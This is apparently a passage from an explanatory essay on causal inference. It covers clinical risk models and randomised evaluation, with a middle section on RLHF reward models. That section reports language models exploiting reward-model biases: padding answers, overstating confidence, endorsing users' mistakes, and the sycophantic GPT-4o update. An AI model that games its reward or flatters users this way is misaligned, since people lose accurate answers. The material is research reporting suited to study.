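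Telling the doctor how past patients were treated would help, because the same calculation then gives N = 1 and the right dose. A better model wouldn't help, because the records of X and Y would be the same in a world where past patients got less treatment and treatment harms people, much as the two towns had identical records of lighters and cancers.

Nyberg and colleagues also simulated doctors who weren't completely certain and gave them predictions from a model trained on 1,000 invented patients. When a doctor was wrong only about the effect of treatment, the prediction corrected the mistake and outcomes improved. But the prediction sometimes led doctors who were wrong only about how past patients had been treated to make a worse choice than they would have made without a model. Errors about the general level of outcomes mattered only when they were extreme.

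The simulated doctors update their beliefs by the rules of probability and know which variables affect which, so they are far more systematic than real ones. The simulation therefore proves that harm is possible but does not estimate how common it is. A real doctor might ignore a surprising prediction, or might treat every low number as a reason to give up. Still, anyone who supplies such a model should state what treatment the patients in its training data received, since doing so takes little effort.

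### Testing the use of the model

If using a model changes treatment, using it is an intervention, and a hospital can test it as one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals get access to the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same for the pneumonia model in 1997, and researchers have since run trials of sepsis alerts. Randomising whole wards rather than individual patients helps because a doctor who learns something from the model while treating one patient may apply it to the next.

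Such a trial would have shown, without anyone needing to know the AUC, that the first hospital's model lowers survival from 55% to 45% and the second hospital's model raises it from 55% to 67.5%.

A trial that randomises individual patients needs about 3,200 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8%. A trial that randomises whole wards needs more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes and each additional one provides less information. If every ward contributes 100 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.02, the trial needs 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 times as many patients, or about 9,500 in each arm.

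Balcarcel and colleagues add that these trials can take several years, during which patients and treatments change and the model may need retraining. The retrained model is a new intervention, so the old result may not apply to it. A result from one hospital may also not hold at another where doctors respond to predictions differently. Some trials would be unethical, for instance if there were already good reason to think the model would deny people a treatment that works. An average can also hide harm to a small group, so researchers need to decide in advance which groups to examine separately.

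Where a trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies, and say that tracking treatment decisions and outcomes in groups chosen beforehand may sometimes be warranted. Tracking gives weaker evidence than a trial because it compares one period with another, but it does measure whether decisions and outcomes change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European medicines regulators call for monitoring after deployment, but that their guidance concentrates on predictive performance. Both groups of researchers also favour models that predict what would happen under a stated treatment, though they would still want a trial to test whether doctors make better decisions with such a model.

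## Reward models: predicting what people prefer, then optimising for it

Hospitals that act on a survival prediction change the outcome being predicted, usually without meaning to. Chatbot developers do something similar on purpose when they train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a second model to write answers that the first one scores highly.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use these choices as labels to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. Then the language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from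 drifting too far from where it started.

### The loss, and where the gap comes in

Reward models usually turn scores into predictions with a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. If a rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and if the rater chooses B, it is 1.31. When 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which gives a prediction of 70%. So a reward model, like the models in the first section, learns a summary of its records. In *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), the pair of answers is the treatment, the rater's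 choice is the outcome, and the prompt is a possible confounder.

In an invented example, raters choose the more thorough of two answers 80% of the time and don't care about length. The more thorough answer is also the longer one in 75% of pairs. A reward model that can detect only length learns that the longer answer wins 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the time, so it scores long answers 0.62 higher than short ones. Its 65% prediction is correct for these pairs, and a held-out test confirms it. The language model then learns to pad its short answers with repetition, which raises their scores by 0.62. The reward model predicts that the padded answers will beat the unpadded versions 65% of the time, but real raters would split evenly because the padding doesn't improve the answers.

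Real reward models read the text, so they can partly detect thoroughness. But as long as they detect it imperfectly, length remains a useful extra clue, and the language model can easily change the length of its answers.

How much the language model exploits such a clue depends on how hard developers push. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of this training, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

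(its original probability) × e^(β × score)

A larger β means stronger optimisation. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every answer that agrees 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects the user. With β = 2, the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 75% of the time, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

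The reward model's reliance on length does no harm if developers only want to forecast which of two existing answers raters will choose, but it matters once a system starts choosing answers because they score highly.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the classic experiment on length. It tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on three collections of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions, votes on a technical forum, and synthetic preferences about dialogue. Answers to the general questions grew from an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. The researchers then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward model's score had risen within each group. These within-group gains accounted for only 2% of the total rise on the general questions, compared with 53% on the technical questions and 27%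 on the dialogues.

Length was more strongly associated with the reward model's scores than with the raters' choices. In the general questions data, raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, but the correlation between length and the model's score among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most of the comparisons, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

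The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the general questions, a language model trained this way beat the original in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as one trained with the real reward model (58%). On the other two collections, training for length did slightly better than training with the real reward model. The judges were other language models, which may favour long answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text and won only 48% of the time. Training for length had apparently improved something else, and the researchers accept that a longer answer can be more informative.

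None of the remedies worked on every dataset. One was to balance the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the technical forum, this produced shorter and better answers. On the dialogues, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On the general questions, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing.

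### Newer reward models, and fixes that move the problem

Developers have since tried to reduce reward models' bias towards longer answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each school mathematics question, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, then with a wordier version of the correct one. The oldest model favoured wordiness, but several newer ones penalised it and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

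All five models also tended to score confident answers higher. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for not expressing doubt, whether or not its answer is correct.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence effects with a simple correction. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated wordy answers from concise ones, or hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. With the length correction, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each mathematics question gave a correct answer 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% without it, so the correction did not reduce accuracy on these questions.

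A correction that looks successful in a test can still fail when a language model trains against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each version. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

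Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers think the training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. That fits the higher confidence, but accuracy could also have fallen because shorter answers gave the model less room to work out or qualify what it said. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

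Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can help one language model and harm another, because they write different answers. Developers therefore have to test the answers that a language model writes after training on the corrected scores, and measure other features besides the one they corrected. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that the researchers examined reported enough to show that its correction worked. Twelve reported better answers after optimisation but didn't check properly for side effects on other features.

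### Causal methods

A more direct approach is to change one feature of an answer and see what happens to the score. *RATE* (2024) does this by having a language model rewrite answers so that they differ only in the feature of interest. It found that simple correlations between a feature and the score gave substantially biased estimates of the feature's effect. The rewriting has to avoid changing other features. When *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a model make a vague answer more precise, for example, it tells the model to keep the length roughly the same. Even a perfect estimate would only describe the reward model, though, and *RATE* leaves open how a language model trained on the scores would behave.

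Other methods try to build the right responses into the reward model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a large language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and to write better and worse versions of answers on one quality at a time. These became new comparisons with known winners. The researchers also attached pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labelled them as ties, since neither answer is any use there. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

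−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when d = 0, and rises to 1.13 when d = 2. A reward model that gives points for length or polish regardless of the question therefore has a higher loss.

With one base model, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%, while an earlier method of making reward models robust reached 82.5%. The improvement was largest on safety and reasoning. But when testers paraphrased the inputs or added irrelevant text, accuracy still fell by 19.8%, only slightly less than the 21.5% drop with the earlier method. Some versions also did worse than the earlier method on difficult chat questions.

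This method gets its extra causal knowledge from a language model's judgement of what makes an answer good. Relying on that judgement is reasonable for arithmetic questions, but less so for questions where the model misses the same things as the raters.

### Agreement with the user

Reward models' bias towards answers that agree with the user is harder to correct than their bias towards long ones. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The correction that worked for length failed here because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

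Shapira and colleagues found the same tendency with a different test. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average reward-model scores of the two sets. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers, which optimises harder for the score, made the result more sycophantic (more likely to endorse the user's mistake) on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

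Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the raters. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward agreement. Agreement may cause raters to choose an answer, whereas in the padding example raters didn't care about length and the reward model treated a correlate of their choices as a cause. If so, a causal method that estimated the effect of every feature on their choices would still show that agreement raises the score. The rater's choice is a proxy label, like cost in the care-management programmes, and developers have to decide that they want something other than what raters choose.

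Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the problem should be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

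OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It gave no separate measurements of each change's effect, so the account doesn't establish how much the ratings signal contributed.

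Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. Its researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches tracked it. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to add evaluations for sycophancy.

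An A/B test normally assigns users at random to the new version or the old one, so it can show how the new version changes the number of people who press thumbs-up. That is a sound causal estimate of the effect on approval, but randomisation can't correct for measuring the wrong outcome. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), posted on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

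### Fresh comparisons and checkable answers

One response is for developers to ask raters to compare answers from the newly trained language model, then retrain the reward model on the results. In the padding example, raters who compared padded answers with the originals would choose each about half the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the developers would soon notice that the predicted 65% was wrong.

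Collecting these comparisons is partly an experiment, because the developers have changed the answers and can see how raters respond. They can always collect missing data by having the language model write long and short answers to the same prompt, unlike the hospital that stopped treating patients with a poor outlook. But training changes many features of the answers at once, much as torcetrapib changed more than HDL, so raters can show that the new answers are worse without showing why. And if raters like agreement, more of their comparisons will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score agreement highly.

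For some tasks, developers can do without human raters. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof. Length and flattery then can't raise the score by themselves, because it depends only on whether the answer passes the check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment that rewarded a language model only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, and its explanations often left people unsure whether to believe a correct answer.

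A check can also be incomplete. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include. Shapira and colleagues would call this a failure of specification. It is often easier to fix than a bias in people's preferences, because a programmer who finds the missing case can add it to the tests.

People's judgement is a good label when the aim is something they can see for themselves, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is enjoyable. It is weaker for medical claims they can't check, or for advice whose results they will only learn later. To find out whether advice on a personal problem had helped, a developer could randomly assign people to different versions of the model and ask them months later how things stood. That would take much longer than counting thumbs-up, and many people might never reply.

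## Models built to answer what would happen under another treatment

A hospital can edit a misleading risk model by hand, or run a trial to find out whether doctors make better decisions with it. Some statisticians propose training the model for the causal question in the first place. For each treatment a that a doctor might choose, such a model estimates

E[Y(a) | X = x]

Prediction under intervention means estimating the average outcome that people with characteristics x would have if all of them received treatment a. An ordinary risk model instead estimates E[Y | X = x], their average outcome under usual care.

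The difference between the predictions with and without a treatment estimates the treatment's benefit, but doctors and patients may want to see both predictions. Sometimes one is enough to guide the decision, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. If a patient's risk without treatment is very low, treatment may be unnecessary however well it works. If the outlook is poor even with treatment, the patient may prefer to go without.

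### How ordinary risk models mislead

Developers usually train risk models on records in which some patients had already received the treatment in question. Van Geloven and colleagues examined three common ways of handling that treatment and found that all three can mislead.

Some developers include the treatment as an input. PREDICT, a model trained on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. One of its inputs is whether the person takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120, the model estimates a risk of 15%. If her doctor changes the medication input to "no", the estimate falls to 11%. People on the medication often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't among the inputs. The medication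 input partly stands in for that history, so the lower estimate is no reason for her to stop taking the medication.

The choice of training patients can mislead in a similar way. Several models trained only on people with heart conditions predicted that obese patients were less likely to die. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who aren't obese are more likely to have some other cause, such as a genetic one. That cause may be more dangerous, and gaining weight wouldn't remove it.

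A model can also mislead when its inputs include consequences of the thing a person might change. A model of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. It also had inputs for respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so its estimate for smoking left out any harm that came through those diseases. That would hide some of the harm but would not by itself make smoking look protective, and van Geloven and colleagues think a second mechanism may have contributed. French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people, even though the researchers who built the model had warned against reading it causally.

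Other developers train only on people who did not have the treatment, hoping to learn the risk without it. A version of PREDICT trained this way would probably still give the woman about 11%, because people who don't take the medication tend to be healthier than she is. Training only on people who had the treatment is also common. A review of models for patients on ECMO, the machine that adds oxygen to the blood, found 58 studies, all of which used only patients who had received it. Eleven explicitly aimed to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO, but their data included no patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable for it.

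Developers can also ignore the treatment, as they did with the pneumonia model. British doctors use QRISK3, which predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar people later began taking statins, so the score doesn't show what would happen to the patient without statins.

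### Estimating both outcomes from a table

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with an infection, some of whom received a drug. These are invented numbers:

| Recorded severity | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild | No | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Severe | Yes | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Severe | No | 100 | 40 | 40% |

About 24% of the patients who got the drug died, compared with 11% of the others. But doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases. To remove the effect of severity, an analyst can weight the death rates as in the examples of the lighters and kidney stones. The usual name for this method is g-computation:

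E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y | T = a, X = x]

If everybody gets the drug, this gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. If nobody gets it, this gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%.

To predict an individual patient's risk, the analyst skips the averaging. A severe patient has a 30% risk with the drug and 40% without it. An ordinary risk model would give 32.5%, because three quarters of the severe patients in the records received the drug.

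With dozens of inputs, most cells of such a table would be empty. Researchers therefore train a supervised model on the treatment and the other inputs together, then run it twice for each patient, once with the treatment and once without it. The doctor with the PREDICT calculator did this and got a misleading answer, because the predictions are causal only if three assumptions also hold.

There must be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded severity, those who got the drug would have been just as likely to die without it as those who didn't get it. Adding a history of high blood pressure to PREDICT's training data would bring it closer to meeting this condition.

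Some patients of each kind must have received the drug and some must have gone without it, a condition known as overlap. If doctors had given the drug to all 400 severe patients, the analyst would have no figure to use in place of the 40%. A supervised model would still produce one by extrapolating from the mild patients. The pneumonia records may have had little overlap for asthmatics, if nearly all of them got intensive care. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a lack of overlap with a protocol that always starts dialysis when a patient's creatinine is above 3.0. Researchers can check for overlap by training a model to predict who gets the treatment. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that high accuracy is a bad sign here, because it means that doctors rarely treated similar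 patients differently.

The treatment must also be well defined. If some patients got twice the usual dose, the 30% applies to a mixture of two treatments. An analyst who mistakes the dose for a confounder and adjusts for it can make the drug's effect disappear. Raising HDL cholesterol would not be a well-defined treatment, because the drugs that raise it differ in their other effects. One person's treatment must also not change another person's outcome. This condition often fails with infections, since curing one patient can protect others.

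### Weighting, trials and repeated decisions

Weighting relies on the same assumptions but models the doctors' choices instead of the deaths. In the example, a severe patient had a 75% chance of getting the drug, so each severe patient who got it counts as 1/0.75 = 1.33 patients. A mild patient had a one-in-six chance, so each mild patient who got it counts as six. The 90 deaths among severe patients who got the drug then count as 120, and the 5 among mild patients who got it count as 30. The total is 150 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 15% again.

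An ordinary predictive model trained on the results of a randomised trial can estimate the outcome under each option. Van Geloven and colleagues say this is the only setting where purely predictive methods can do so. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. Participants also stop taking their medicine or drop out, so a trial that randomises people at the start may not show what years of continuous treatment would do. Researchers have proposed combining trial data with ordinary medical records to extend the results to more people.

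Doctors also make many treatment decisions in sequence, which makes the effects harder to estimate. With sepsis, they may give fluids at one o'clock, check the blood pressure at two and then decide whether to give more. The two o'clock reading is a confounder for the second decision, because it affects both the treatment and the patient's chances, but it is also a result of the first decision. Comparing only patients with the same reading hides part of the first dose's effect, and ignoring the reading leaves the second decision confounded. With g-computation, an analyst can deal with this by predicting the blood pressure that would follow the first dose, then the outcome that would follow a second dose at that blood pressure. Each step needs its own data and must meet the same assumptions.

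### A severity variable that nobody recorded

Now suppose the doctors in the example also judged how frail each patient looked but did not write it down. Feng and colleagues mention this kind of informal judgement as a reason why causal estimates from records can fail. The drug has harsh side effects, so the doctors mostly spared frail patients. If somebody had recorded frailty, the 400 severe cases would have looked like this:

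| Severe patients | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not frail | Yes | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| Not frail | No | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Frail | Yes | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Frail | No | 80 | 36 | 45% |

The totals match the earlier table, but the drug now raises the death rate by 5 points in both groups. It had looked beneficial because most of the severe patients who went without it were frail. G-computation with both severity and frailty gives a death rate of 33.75% among severe patients with the drug and 28.75% without it. If the drug makes no difference in mild cases, the death rates for all 1,000 patients are 16.5% and 14.5%. A hospital that relied on the first analysis would have expected to save 40 lives per 1,000 patients by giving everybody the drug instead of nobody, but there would have been 20 more deaths.

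The analyst can't discover this from the first table. Weighting doesn't help, because it gives the same 15% and 19% as g-computation. Tjandra and colleagues suggest checking whether the results of several methods agree. Agreement makes a modelling mistake less likely, but these two methods agree because they share the same false assumption.

Two other checks are more useful here. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, frail patients make up 80% of the severe patients who went without the drug and 20% of those who got it, and frailty more than doubles the risk of death. A doctor who knew the ward could judge whether a difference that large was plausible. Researchers can also run the same analysis on a treatment they know has no effect, called a negative control. If the control were a vitamin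 that doctors also tended not to give frail patients, it would appear to save lives, and the researchers would know that something was wrong with the analysis.

Tjandra and colleagues see causal machine learning as a powerful tool for producing hypotheses, which researchers should test in randomised trials or against what they know about biology before treating them as findings. This is a sensible rule for a new treatment, but doctors sometimes have to decide without a trial. In that case, an estimate that passes these checks is better evidence than the raw difference between 24% and 11%.

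### Choosing between causal models

A held-out test set contains each patient's outcome under only one treatment, so developers can't use it to compare an estimated effect with the true one. The model that best predicts the observed outcomes can be worse at estimating effects than a model that predicts them less accurately.

Suppose again that recorded severity is the only confounder, so that severe patients have a 30% risk with the drug and a 40% risk without it. Two models make these predictions for them:

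| | Risk with the drug | Risk without it | Estimated effect | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 40% | −10 points | 0 |
| Model A | 30% | 46% | −16 points | 9 |
| Model B | 34% | 44% | −10 points | 16 |

The last column is the average squared distance from the true risks, in squared percentage points. Model A is wrong by 6 points, but only for the quarter of severe patients who didn't get the drug, so its excess error is 0.25 × 6² = 9. Model B is wrong by 4 points for everybody. A developer using squared error would choose Model A, but Model B estimates the effect exactly because its errors cancel out.

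Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, compared several criteria that developers could use instead. The one that did best on average is called the R-risk:

average of [(Y − m(X)) − (T − e(X)) × τ(X)]²

Here m(X) is the average outcome of patients with characteristics X, e(X) is the share of them who got the treatment, and τ(X) is the model's estimate of the treatment's effect. The developer has to estimate m and e from the data. The R-risk measures how well the estimated effect accounts for how far the outcomes of treated and untreated patients are from their shared average.

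For severe patients, m is 32.5% and e is 0.75. An effect of −10 points puts treated patients 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points below the average and untreated patients 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points above it, which gives the correct 30% and 40%. Model A's effect of −16 points gives 28.5% and 44.5%, which are both wrong, so Model B has the lower R-risk.

Doutreligne and Varoquaux tested the criteria on 1,000 simulated datasets and on three collections that combined real patients' characteristics with invented treatment effects, so they knew the right answers. In the simulations with good overlap, choosing by R-risk gave a model whose error in estimating the effect was only 1% larger than the best candidate's. Choosing by ordinary squared error made it 10% larger. Another criterion, which some causal methods use, made it 100% larger in the same simulations, although they call squared error the worst criterion.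 Using a criterion designed for causal questions therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice.

Choosing a model became harder when treated and untreated patients had less in common. The agreement between the criteria's rankings of the models and the correct ranking fell from 0.9 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect. When the treatment effects were very large compared with other differences between patients, a weighted version of squared error did slightly better than the R-risk.

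The R-risk also cannot detect a missing confounder. If frailty matters, as in the second table, the R-risk calculated from recorded severity is still lower for a model that estimates an effect of −10 points for severe patients than for one that estimates the true effect of +5. The R-risk helps developers choose between models when the assumptions hold, but they need other evidence for those assumptions.

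### Models trained on whole medical histories

Developers have also started to train generative models on medical records, much as language models learn from text. The best-known is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They turned each person's history into a sequence of diagnoses with the age at each, and trained the model to predict the next diagnosis and when it would come. By repeating this prediction, the model can generate possible futures for a person, up to and including death.

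The training data came from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and covered 1,256 diagnoses. The average AUC was about 0.76 for people held back from training, and about 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It was 0.67 for 1.9 million people in Denmark, without retraining. The model predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar.

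The simulations predict disease less well for individuals than for populations. In the first year of each simulation, 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct, and this fell to under 14% after 20 years. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time. But the simulations matched overall disease rates among people in their early seventies well, which would help a health service plan its hospitals.

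Delphi-2M also learned how UK Biobank collected its data, much as the X-ray networks learned to recognise hospitals. Some volunteers' histories include hospital records and others' don't. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Part of this difference may be real, because people who have been in hospital are often sicker. But Shmatko and colleagues think some of the associations the model learned come only from gaps in the data.

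The researchers caution against treating the relationships in the model as causes that people could use to change their future health. The model has no inputs for drugs or operations, so a doctor can't enter them. It does have inputs for smoking, alcohol and body mass, and somebody could change "smoker" to "non-smoker" and generate a new forecast. That would repeat the mistake with PREDICT's medication input. The researchers suggest adding prescriptions in a later version, which would probably improve the forecasts but would also give users more inputs to misread in this way.

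Some of the proposed uses need only a forecast. For example, a health authority could add up the predictions to see where demand for care will grow. Shmatko and colleagues also suggest finding people who would benefit most from a diagnostic test, or whose risk is high enough for screening before the usual age. A forecast can identify people who are likely to get a disease, but a trial is needed to find out whether early screening helps them.

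### Would more data close the gap?

Shmatko and colleagues found that their model improved with more training data and, up to a point, with more parameters. One might naturally hope that a much larger model, trained on whole countries' records, would eventually learn what treatments do.

Mesinovic and colleagues cite a mathematical result against this, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which generalises the problem of the two towns with identical records. Without additional causal assumptions, associations don't in general determine what an action would do, or what would have happened to a particular person if a different action had been taken. Van Geloven and colleagues likewise say that the problems with risk models are structural and that flexible methods and large datasets won't remove them.

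The frailty example shows why more patients don't help. With 300 treated and 100 untreated severe patients, the estimated effect is −10 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 100 times as many patients, the margin falls to about 1 point, but the true effect is still +5, so the hospital becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

Richer records could help, though. If nurses' notes describe a patient as frail, a model that can process text could adjust for frailty even if the database has no column for it. Tjandra and colleagues consider this an advantage of machine learning, which can use notes and images that older statistical methods handle badly. But as records capture more of what doctors consider, treatment decisions may become more predictable from those records, leaving fewer similar patients who received different treatments. The data could then meet the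 assumption about confounding but not the one about overlap.

The theorem also concerns only observational data, and training data can include the results of experiments. Many health records contain no such results, but the published literature contains many. A language model trained on medical papers can correctly state that torcetrapib raised the death rate, even though the association between HDL and heart attacks suggests the opposite. Researchers ran the trial and published the result, so the model doesn't have to infer the effect from correlations. This makes it useful for questions that have already been tested. For a new drug, or a patient unlike those in the trials, its answer would still depend on the assumption that the known results apply.

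Experimental data also help only if the training method uses them well. Mesinovic and colleagues describe CausalBench, a test of how well programs work out which genes control which others. The data include cells in which scientists had deliberately disturbed particular genes. At first, established methods that used these experiments did no better than methods that used only observations. After a public competition, new methods used the experiments more effectively and performed substantially better.

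Scale alone can't close the gap between predicting outcomes and predicting the effects of treatment, but a large model could narrow it by drawing on many experiments. Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal language for methods that lack the evidence to support it. A developer who claims that a model predicts the effects of treatment should be able to say which experiments or assumptions the predictions depend on.

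### The dispute in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have argued about whether models without a causal basis are worth using. Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, concluded that simple models of this kind "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". They imagine a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of gaining weight on an antipsychotic. The psychiatrist still doesn't know whether to recommend exercise or change the drug, and would probably recommend exercise even if the risk were 20%.

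Krishnadas and colleagues also describe an invented patient, Mr A, who gains weight on an antipsychotic. His doctor follows the evidence on average effects by switching the drug and recommending exercise, and Mr A quickly loses weight. But he has undiagnosed diabetes and becomes dangerously ill. They use the case to argue that doctors need estimates of individual effects. It isn't a very good example, because a causal model trained on the same records would also have missed the diabetes unless somebody had tested his blood sugar.

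Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in a reply also titled *Precision psychiatry*, called the conclusion "overstated and misleading". They argue that if trials have shown that an intervention works on average, a risk model can help by finding the people who most need it. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the risk that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Clinicians can offer people at high risk more frequent appointments, treatment for drug use or help with housing. The relevant risk is the one under current care, because the aim is to find people for whom that care isn't enough. Seyedsalehi and colleagues agree that choosing between treatments requires causal methods, but point out that these methods depend on assumptions nobody can fully test and that their predictions are hard to validate.

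Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2026) replied in April, in a paper also titled *Precision psychiatry*, that giving standard treatment to high-risk patients is "actuarial triage" rather than precision medicine. Two patients with the same 80% risk might need different treatments, one for cholesterol and the other for blood sugar, and the score doesn't show which treatment each needs. They accepted that non-causal models can help with triage if nobody presents them as tools for choosing a treatment. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* (2026), from a study group of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, takes a similar position.

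By then the two sides disagreed more about terminology than about what risk models can do. Seyedsalehi and colleagues are right that the original claim was too strong, since some decisions about who gets scarce appointments can't wait for estimates of individual treatment effects. But their argument depends on people at higher risk gaining more from the help. There was no sign of this in the Camden trial, and it was clearly false for the student-aid reminders. The study they cite for OxMIV tests how well the tool predicts violence, not whether extra appointments prevent it.

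Krishnadas and colleagues' own proposal faces a similar difficulty because, they write, psychiatric records typically violate the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Factors such as a patient's insight into the illness are unrecorded or poorly measured, which is a good reason to distrust causal estimates from those records. They therefore recommend that psychiatrists use evidence from randomised trials to estimate individual effects, even if only approximately.

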